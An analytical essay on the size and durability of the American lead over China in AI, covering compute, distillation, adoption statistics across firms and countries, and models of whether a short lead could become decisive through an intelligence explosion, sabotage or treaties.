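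The calculated lag closely matches the measured one, which is encouraging but can't confirm how much distillation contributes. Chinese developers could also be closer than their compute predicts if they used their chips much more efficiently than American developers do. ChinaTalk considers this unlikely because developers with more compute can run more experiments and so find more efficient methods. The headline figures don't appear to include the two months that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased models. Adding them would put the present lag at eight or nine months.

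If China were cut off, its lag would take at least 6.5 months to double from 6.5 months to 13, because even a follower that stopped completely falls behind by only one month each month. In practice it would take much longer, because Chinese developers would keep making progress on their own. The 13 months would be a calendar lag, meaning the time since the leader was at China's level, not the time China would need to catch up.

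### Compute, algorithms and copying

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that a shortage of compute limits Chinese developers, that they have stayed close through distillation and gaps in the export controls, and that closing both routes could lengthen the American lead. In December, however, Kaplan wrote that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years had come from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building or training models. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

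How easily followers can copy the leader depends partly on where the gains come from. If they come mainly from larger training runs, a follower may know exactly how the leader built its model but be unable to afford to build one. Restricting chips would then protect the lead well, except against distillation, which lets a follower benefit from computing the leader has already done. If the gains come mainly from better algorithms, a leaked idea can help a follower as much as a large shipment of chips, so secrecy matters more.

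Kaplan's figure also makes a single frontier training run look more attainable. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Epoch AI's data. That is a seventeenth of Kaplan's upper limit, though some Claude models were also well below it. A Chinese developer with enough smuggled or rented chips could probably manage a run of that size if it knew how to use them as efficiently as Anthropic does.

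Some of Kaplan's evidence suggests that distillation could copy many of the recent gains. He compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came after pretraining, from training that a distiller can partly skip.

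Distillation may now recover less of the lead than it did in 2025, if more of the progress now comes from pretraining. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2, with a further gain in the next, unreleased model. Followers can use a stronger model's answers to imitate many of its skills, but they can't learn from those answers how its developer improved the pretraining.

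Chips matter even for progress in algorithms, because researchers discover and test new algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A shortage of chips therefore slows Chinese developers' own discoveries more than it slows their use of American ones. American secrecy hinders copying more than invention, so a follower facing both would lose some of its ability to do each.

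## From the best model to its use across firms and countries

American companies make the best AI models, but many other countries use AI more widely. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked the United States 21st, with 31.3 percent of its working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 percent, although no developer there has made the leading model.

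### Counting people

Microsoft measures the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). A person who asked a chatbot one question therefore counts as much as one who used it all day. Microsoft bases the estimate partly on anonymised data from Windows computers and adjusts for other devices. For the second quarter of 2026, Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) puts the share at 73.3 percent in the UAE, 33 percent in the United States and 18.8 percent worldwide.

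Anthropic's Economic Index measures the amount of use instead of the number of users, but only for Claude. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 2 percent of the use and 1 percent of that population would score 2. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports scores of 6.4 for Australia, 0.96 for Brazil and 0.14 for Haiti. India is Claude's second-largest market but ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026).

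A high score doesn't necessarily mean that businesses are using AI. THD's *IA : la Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays* reports that Tunisia scores 1.4, but that more than half of its Claude conversations in May 2026 were for coursework, compared with 16 percent worldwide.

### Counting firms

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied. The next table, from Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, gives averages by firm size for the 12 weeks to early October.

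| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Part of the difference between large and small firms comes from the survey question, since a large firm can answer yes even if only one department uses AI. AI use varies as much by industry as by firm size. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and about 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

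European figures are similar. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8 percent two years earlier. The OECD's average for its members was also about a fifth. In Europe too, large firms are more likely to use AI. Nearly three-quarters of large firms in Czechia used it in 2026, according to Podnikatel.cz's *Zdvojnásobil se počet českých firem, které používají AI*.

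Some other measures are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, based on payment records from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers may not be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

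The Census figure also counts every firm equally, whether it is a corner shop or a national bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but these firms employed 32 percent of the workers.

Much of this use is shallow. Of the American firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of small businesses that had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme. Although 86 percent used AI, only 18 percent of those users had fully built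 it into their core operations.

### Faster than the personal computer

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared generative AI with earlier technologies. In their survey of August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch, about 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI. Personal computers reached only 20 percent in the three years after IBM launched its model in 1981. The internet reached 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. (Microsoft's American figure for 2026 is lower than this survey's for 2024, which shows how much depends on the method.)

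AI spread quickly partly because people already owned the devices and connections it needed. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. In Comin and Mestieri's terms, AI arrived in most countries almost at once, but its intensity of use still varies widely.

### Who gains and who knows

Rank models explain much of the pattern in these figures. Firms use AI most in industries where people work with text, code and data, and so have the most to gain. Anthropic finds that use per person rises strongly with income per person. We would expect this if saving an hour of work is worth more where wages are higher, though richer countries also have better internet access. Firms with no plans to use AI most often told the Census Bureau that this was because AI was "not applicable" to their business, according to the NC Department of Commerce's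 *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

The smallest firms also fit a rank model. A firm can buy chatbot subscriptions one worker at a time, unlike a farmer buying a reaper, so a two-person consultancy may gain as much per worker as a bank does.

Firms also predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of American firms planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched those plans (Federal Reserve, 2026). Firms can't plan to adopt a technology they haven't heard of, so lack of awareness was probably not what had held most new users back.

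But many people don't know what to do with AI. Not knowing what it can do was the second most common reason firms gave for having no plans to use it. In MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 41 percent of workers said it was unclear how AI applied to their business, and only about one in ten had been offered formal training. Employees experimenting on their own drove adoption more often than managers did, so word of mouth plays a role. Some of the firms that answered "not applicable" may also have wrongly concluded that they have no use for AI because they don't know what it can do.

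The UAE's government teaches AI in state schools from kindergarten and plans to train 80,000 federal employees in it. In Bass's model, such instruction is an outside source of information.

In the Census survey, the share of firms using AI averaged 17.9, 18.9, 20.8 and 23.3 percent over four successive 12-week periods, each of which counts every group of firms once. The share grew by 6 percent, then 10, then 12. By Young's test, contagion alone can't produce growth that speeds up like this if the technology stays the same. AI improved a great deal during the year, so the simplest explanation is that more firms found it worth using. Some may instead have been waiting for others to go first. Only about a tenth of firms answer the survey, so a change in who replies could also have affected the trend.

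A few months earlier, the same survey had seemed to show that business adoption was flat. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported this using results from late 2025, which were based on an older, narrower question.

### When it pays to wait for a better model

A firm that understands AI and would gain from it may still have good reason to delay. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait. Its real-options model puts a value on being able to decide later. The firm can't recover the cost of installation, which includes connecting the system to its data and redesigning work around it. A system built for today's models may also capture only part of the benefit of better ones.

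Suppose that installation costs $100,000, that today's models would earn the firm $60,000 a year, and that the firm looks two years ahead. If models don't improve, installing now brings in $120,000, for a profit of $20,000. Waiting a year leaves too little time to recover the cost.

Now suppose that next year's models would earn $180,000 in a newly installed system. A rigid system installed today would capture only 20 percent of the $120,000 improvement, so it would earn $84,000 in its second year. The firm would make a profit of $44,000 by installing now, which is more than before, but $80,000 by waiting. Faster progress makes AI more valuable to the firm but also gives it a reason to delay installation.

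A pilot might be better still. If it costs $10,000 and teaches the staff enough to raise next year's earnings by 20 percent, the profit is $106,000. The table also includes a more adaptable system that captures 80 percent of the improvement.

| Choice | No progress | Fast progress, rigid system | Fast progress, adaptable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | $20,000 | $44,000 | $116,000 |
| Pilot now, decide next year | −$10,000 | $106,000 | $106,000 |
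| Wait, decide next year | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If next year's models were equally likely to earn $300,000 or $60,000, the average would still be $180,000, and installing the rigid system now would still make $44,000 on average. But a firm that waited could install only in the good case, and its profit would average $100,000 instead of $80,000.

The model largely leaves out competition. In the example, the firm should install even the rigid system now if delay would cost it more than $62,000 in lost customers. Tewari, who invests in AI companies, hasn't tested his theory on real firms. The theory predicts widespread but shallow use, but he acknowledges that a firm with many pilots may be learning or may simply be failing to commit.

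The argument applies only to costs that a firm can't get back. A firm doesn't need to put off buying a chatbot subscription that it can cancel next month. Rapid progress can therefore speed up light use while delaying the deeper changes that would raise productivity, in the leading country as much as elsewhere.

### Can AI do its own integration?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society will take decades to absorb AI, however quickly models improve. Developers have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

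Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect safety concerns to determine how quickly AI is adopted. One of their examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who already suspected an infection. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools slowly.

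Organisations add delays of their own, as they did with electric motors. Kristina McElheran, who studied early business use of AI, told MIT Sloan that when a firm changes one part of a system, the other parts have to keep up. Regulation can also require a human to approve a decision even where a model would do better.

AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it needs no new factories, and a developer can deliver a better model over the internet to every customer on the same day. AI could also do much of the work of integrating itself into a firm. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that an AI system as able as a human worker could read a company's files and messages in minutes, so it would be easier to integrate than a new employee. He thought adoption was slow mostly because models still lacked important abilities.

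In the earlier example, suppose AI did most of the installation and cut its cost to $10,000. The firm would then have no reason to delay, because installing a system now and replacing it next year would earn a total profit of $220,000, compared with $196,000 from the pilot and $170,000 from waiting.

But it would not remove the other obstacles. An AI system might connect itself to a hospital's records overnight, but the hospital would still need evidence that the system was safe and somebody to take responsibility for its mistakes. Patel's reply is more convincing for work such as programming, where people can usually catch and undo mistakes easily. The accelerating use in the Census figures gives his reply some support, but the figures count any use at all, so we can't tell from them whether deep integration has become faster.

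### China at home and abroad

Ding thinks China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023), he divided the indicators in a global innovation index into those that measure how well a country innovates and those that measure how well it spreads innovations. China's average rank was about 14th on the first group and about 47th on the second. He argued that China's success with consumer technology such as mobile payments had misled observers, because its businesses had been slower to adopt tools such as cloud computing.

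The evidence on AI use in China is contradictory. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's early estimates of AI use as 15.4 percent for China and 26.3 percent for the United States, a gap that would fit Ding's view. But Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft has limited coverage of parts of China. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Neither the estimates nor the survey count measures how deeply businesses use AI, which matters most for Ding's argument.

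The Chinese government is trying to speed up adoption. Its 2025 "AI+" plan aims for AI agents and devices to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls these targets vague and hard to quantify.

Chinese models have spread abroad. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though both had the same score on one index. Developers had also published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. An earlier report by Microsoft (2026) found that DeepSeek was popular in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and increasingly popular across Africa, where partnerships with firms such as Huawei helped it spread.

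These exports don't refute Ding, because he is asking how well Chinese firms put new technology to work, and a foreign company that adapts Qwen relies on its own engineers. The number of derived models also doesn't measure how many people use them.

### Selling access without the know-how

A foreign mill that bought a British spinning machine could take it apart and try to copy it, but a company that pays for access to a closed model receives only the model's answers. A bank in Singapore might use Claude to check contracts and save as much time as a bank in New York, but it wouldn't learn how Anthropic trained the model. The main exception is distillation, which uses one model's answers to train another. If the bank ran an open-weight Qwen model on its own computers instead, it would still depend on Alibaba or another developer for a better one.

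Selling access therefore spreads the benefits of a lead while keeping most of the know-how at home, so it can narrow the gap between countries in using AI without narrowing the gap in building it. The seller also keeps the revenue and the power to cut customers off. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users days after launch, when the discovery of a way around its safeguards led to sudden export controls. The suspension made open-weight models more attractive to foreign customers, because nobody can withdraw a copy they already have.

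The American government could try to keep the benefits at home by reserving the best models for American users. Foreign firms would then have to use weaker models until other developers caught up. But American developers would lose income from foreign customers, and Chinese developers would gain customers, much as Britain's ban on exporting machinery created business for machine-makers abroad.

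## The argument that a few months could be enough

A follower that gets every new model six months late normally loses about six months of benefits. Some writers think the same delay could one day cost a country its independence, because they expect AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. Their argument makes four claims:

1. AI will greatly speed up AI research.
2. The leader's gains will outrun what followers can copy.
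3. The leader will be able to turn the resulting gap into power before followers reach the same point.
4. Rivals will not stop the leader in time.

The argument fails if any of these is false. If all four are true, a short lead in AI could meet the conditions for a decisive advantage, even though short leads in satellites and hydrogen bombs never did.

### Where the argument comes from

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo answered people who doubted that one AI project could dominate the world. They expected AI to change the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, with no project far ahead of the rest. Kokotajlo accepted this forecast, but he thought a country 30 years ahead of its rivals during and after the Industrial Revolution could probably have conquered them. If everything happened 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years might give the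 same advantage.

He later found a mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. Suppose a company has 36 ideas that its rivals lack, and each rival comes up with 12 new ideas a year. The rivals need three years to catch up. If AI makes them ten times as inventive, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company would need 360 ideas that its rivals lack.

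Whether a lead of a few months is enough for a company to dominate depends on where its progress comes from. If every company keeps its discoveries secret, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. If most progress comes from public research that everyone can use, the lead in time shrinks. Even so, Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start would probably get far enough ahead to dominate.

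Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more forceful version of the argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, will do the work of billions of scientists and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that "mere months" might suffice if AI improved fast enough.

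For a lead of a few months to be enough, AI would have to improve very quickly. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, AI might keep improving faster and faster through better software alone, without any more chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion, and think it could produce dramatically more capable systems within months.

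Anthropic's paper of May 2026 describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. In the other, the United States hasn't closed the gaps in its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. Chinese hackers have got further into American infrastructure, and cheap Chinese models and data centres have spread across poorer countries.

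In that unfavourable version, the United States still leads by a few months, but Anthropic regards the outcome as a failure. Its paper therefore supports the view that a lead of a year or two would be very valuable, but offers little support for the idea that a few months would be enough.

### When six months matters

The value of a six-month lead depends on how long AI takes to go from automating research to surpassing human scientists. On Gan's illustrative path, the leader takes 18 months and reaches the halfway point only in month 15. When the leader finishes, a follower six months behind is 29 percent of the way, where the leader was in month 12.

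The next table shows longer and shorter versions of this path, with the follower always six months behind. The last column shows steady progress for comparison.

| Time the leader takes | Follower's progress when the leader finishes, with acceleration | The same, with steady progress |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 10% | 33% |
| 18 months | 29% | 67% |
| 3 years | 49% | 83% |
| 6 years | 67% | 92% |
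| 15 years | 83% | 97% |

If the change takes nine months, the follower has barely begun when the leader finishes. If it takes 15 years, the two are close throughout, and a six-month lead matters about as much as it does for other technologies. Gan cites forecasts for this period with medians of 9 to 18 months. But the fastest forecast also gives a one-in-ten chance that it will last longer than 3.6 years, and the slowest gives the same chance that it will last longer than 15.5 years.

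How far the follower gets depends on the shape of the path, which Gan assumed, as well as its length. If progress were steady over the 18 months, the follower would be two-thirds of the way along instead of less than a third. In Gan's own 36-month version, compute keeps doubling every six months, so even more of the progress comes near the end, and the follower gets only 40 percent of the way.

Even on the 18-month path, the largest gap doesn't last long. The leader doesn't get more than half the path ahead until about month 17, and the follower passes the halfway point in month 21. The leader would therefore have about four months to use an advantage of that size, or longer if its models kept improving after they surpassed human scientists.

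### Can AI research keep speeding itself up?

In Eth and Davidson's model, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. But researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

A simple version of the model shows what decides the outcome. Let r be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, each doubling also makes research twice as fast. The time each doubling takes is therefore

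2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the previous one. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table supposes that the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly the recent pace according to Eth and Davidson.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Time until software is 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
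| 0.5 | 6 months | 8 years | 15.5 years |

Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, because AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. They estimate that effort from the number of human researchers. But those researchers also had more chips to experiment with every year, so some of the progress they credit to people may have come from the chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips would stay the same.

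The AI Futures Project considered a company with 1,000 times as many researchers as before, all of them AI systems as good as the best people in the field, but no extra compute. It estimated that research would speed up only 25-fold, because the researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. If the same relationship held for smaller increases, doubling the number of AI researchers would speed up research by only about 38 percent. With r at 2, the chip shortage would be enough to stop progress from accelerating.

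Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. If the computing power needed for an experiment halved whenever the number of AI researchers doubled, progress could accelerate again. They also reply that more efficient training could shorten the months it takes to train each new model. If training time doesn't fall, a six-month lead may amount to only one or two generations of models.

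Past data can't easily settle this, because compute and the number of researchers usually grew together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore calls for direct tests. For example, a company could give similar research teams very different amounts of compute and measure how much each achieves.

The newest evidence shows that AI can do much of the work of AI research, but it shows less clearly how much this speeds up the research. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for about the same time, five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted that AI will do all of their companies' research by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR is that it will do more than 99 percent of the tasks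 by 2032.

Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had begun a new, faster trend, but Epoch AI's tests of released models had found no recent acceleration by August 2026. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, counting unreleased models as well as released ones.

If progress is twice as fast as before, a six-month lead covers about as much progress as a one-year lead used to. For a six-month lead to match the 20 to 30 years that separated the two sides in the Gulf War, progress would have to be 40 to 60 times as fast, in weapons as well as AI. These measurements come from a period when people still directed much of the research, so they don't rule out a far larger acceleration once AI does all of it. But IFP also thinks full automation might only keep progress at its current pace, for example if each new discovery becomes harder to make.

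### Can followers keep up by copying?

A follower that copies the leader may still fall behind if the leader accelerates. In Gan's full model, the follower does its own research and also closes about 11 percent of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Solving his equations for the 18-month path puts the follower a little over a third of the way along when the leader finishes. Copying at that rate leaves it only about a month ahead of where it would be if it had stayed exactly six months behind.

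The leader could also make copying harder by keeping its best models to itself, because nobody can distil a model without seeing its answers. But a company that doesn't sell its best model gives up income it may need for chips, and Kokotajlo lists this among the things that could shorten a lead. A government that wanted the lead to last could pay for the research instead.

The methods behind a secret model can still leak. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why all the large AI companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Tighter security would slow the leaks, but it might slow the research too. Many researchers would quit if their company moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

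Theft could erase the lead. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner warns that China could steal an automated AI researcher and begin its own intelligence explosion. If it took fewer precautions than the United States, it might even finish first.

How much a theft helps depends on how much compute the thief has. Suppose a follower steals the leader's model in month 12 of the 18-month path and then relies on its own research. Gan assumes that research goes twice as fast with four times the compute. A follower with a ninth of the leader's compute would therefore work at a third of the leader's speed. When the leader finished, the follower would be 43 percent of the way along, compared with 29 percent without the theft. A thief with half the leader's compute would reach 66 percent.

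Parrack estimates the American advantage in compute at nine to one, but that ratio compares whole countries. The AI Futures Project pointed out that China could concentrate its chips in one national project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, that national project has 10 percent of the world's advanced AI compute and the largest American company has 15 to 20 percent, so a theft would be much more damaging than if the gap were nine to one.

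Anthropic expects the difference in compute to grow. It cites a projection that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also argues that extra compute leads to better algorithms, which then help build the next model. This would give the leader a growing advantage even without a software intelligence explosion. That advantage would be smaller if followers could keep getting those algorithms through leaks, or chips through smuggling and renting.

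### From better models to power

An AI system may design a new weapon in an afternoon, but people still have to build and deploy it. The Gulf War shows how long deployment alone can take. The coalition already had its guided bombs and night sights when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but it did not start bombing until January 1991 or attack on the ground until late February. Moving existing weapons and troops into place would therefore have used up most of a six-month lead. A country whose AI had just designed such weapons would also have to test them, manufacture them and train people to use them.

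Aschenbrenner also expects robots to speed up manufacturing, and thinks the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. But a short head start in fast growth doesn't make one economy much larger than another. Suppose two countries of equal size both begin growing by 30 percent a year, one of them six months before the other. The first will be at most 14 percent larger. To get much further ahead, it would need a much longer head start or a growth rate that the follower couldn't match.

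He briefly acknowledges that unknown scientific limits and practical frictions could slow things down. His main reply is that the leader wouldn't need near-perfect technology, and that older armed forces would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years. That may be right, but a follower six months behind would have spent most of those years building similar weapons. The leader would stay far ahead only if factories and laboratories progressed so fast that six-month-old weapons were obsolete.

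Some kinds of power depend less on factories. Situational Awareness suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down another country's armed forces by hacking them. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, with access to its Mythos Preview model, fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who had the model first could presumably have found and exploited many of the same flaws. This supports Anthropic's claim that governments could field some new abilities within weeks.

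A successful cyberattack could do enormous damage without giving the attacker control of the target country. Defenders can repair their systems, disconnect them or use their own slightly older models to look for flaws. The Firefox developers' work also made the browser safer for everyone, including people in countries that are behind in AI.

Nuclear weapons are an even greater obstacle. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could overcome them by using better sensors to find submarines, mouse-sized drones to sabotage missiles, and interceptors to shoot down whatever was left. The leader would need large numbers of each, and would have to be almost certain that they would work together the first time. If its overwhelming superiority lasted only four months, it would have little time to test the plan on a smaller enemy before the advantage began to shrink.

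### Sabotage, alliances and treaties

A country that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to interfere. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, develops this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. As *The New Cold War* reports, the paper proposes a form of deterrence modelled on Cold War nuclear strategy. Each country would know that if it tried to dominate the others through AI, they could sabotage the attempt, first by cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres.

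Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation after an attack, but a country using sabotage to prevent AI dominance would have to act before the leader finished, so it would have to know how close the leader was. That would be difficult on a path like Gan's, where the leader is less than a third of the way along with six months to go. Satellites can detect new data centres, but the leader wouldn't need any in a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson similarly argue that rules based on amounts of computing power would soon be out of date, so governments would have to monitor companies' research and test their most powerful internal models.

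Poor information could also lead to sabotage when there was no real danger. The leader might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war, and a government that expected an attack might hide its research or build data centres underground. The threat of sabotage could still make a leader more cautious, since a single successful attack might set it back by more than its few months' lead.

Alliances could help or hinder the leader. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want democracies to act together, and the American lead in compute already depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If those countries came to fear American domination, they could refuse to supply more chips or chipmaking machines. This threat would be powerful over several years, but it would do little to stop a leader that already had enough chips and needed only a few more months.

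Rivals might instead agree to stop at the same time. Aschenbrenner calls this hope "fanciful", because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking the agreement. Gan used a model to work out how good inspections would have to be to remove that temptation. In his example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side finds out too late. If p is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, cheating is no better than complying when

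p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5

This gives a p of about 32 percent, so inspections can deter cheating even if they would miss it two times out of three.

But inspections get harder during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips. After two years, inspectors would have less than half as long to discover cheating and would need to be about twice as effective. In Gan's example, the cost of inspections exceeds the benefit of the agreement after 19 months. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could hold until about month 32. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

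Gan also considered two countries with equal models and equal compute. If a secret advance had to gain 12 months of progress to be decisive, an agreement could last about a year at his original inspection costs. If six months were enough, the countries could not reach an agreement at all. So if Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could be decisive, his case that treaties would fail is also stronger, unless inspections become much cheaper.

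### A lead that policymakers take for granted

Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, objects in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments are already making policy as if a lead in AI would last. Abiri calls this the durable lead assumption. A government that removes safety rules to speed up its companies gives up protection for a few months' advantage. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the advantage lasts, and that supporters of the policy have not shown that it will.

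His evidence is how quickly Chinese models caught up in 2024. On Arena's leaderboard, the American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024.

Visitors' votes and a test that the best models had nearly mastered made the lead look closer to disappearing than it was. Most estimates from 2026 still put Chinese models four to nine months behind. The lead has remained short but has lasted longer than Abiri's figures suggested.

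Some evidence supports Anthropic's proposed lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP estimates that China would lag by about 13 months without distillation, which matches the lower end of that range. The United States would have that lead only if it stopped distillation almost completely and kept its full advantage in chips. A 24-month lead would require a larger advantage in compute than IFP assumed, or the leader's AI would have to speed up its research more than China's AI did.

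## When economic feedback widens a lead

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI transforming research and industry within months. A lead could also grow slowly, if the leading country earned more from AI, spent the money on chips, and used them to pull further ahead. In a study for RAND, Tobias Sytsma models both routes to find when a head start fades and when it becomes a decisive economic advantage, in which the gap keeps widening whatever the follower can realistically do. The term covers only economic strength, and Sytsma does not claim that a country with such an advantage could force others to obey it.

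### Three gaps

The model has two countries or blocs, a leader and a follower, whose AI can do any work a person can. It tracks three gaps between them:

- **Technology (x):** how much better the leader's technology is.
- **Deployment (z):** how much more AI adds to the leader's workforce.
- **Hardware (h):** how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and power.

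Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of zero means the two sides are equal, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader is twice as far along. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a gap of 1.39 means the leader is four times as far along.

The gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, and they widen the three gaps for a set period and then fade. The leader learns only from AI it has the hardware to run, so the first equation uses the smaller of z and h. The last term of the second equation slows deployment once it exceeds what the hardware can support. The income gap, y, is the technology gap plus either the deployment gap, if investment responds quickly, or the hardware gap, if hardware is the limit.

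| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
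| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

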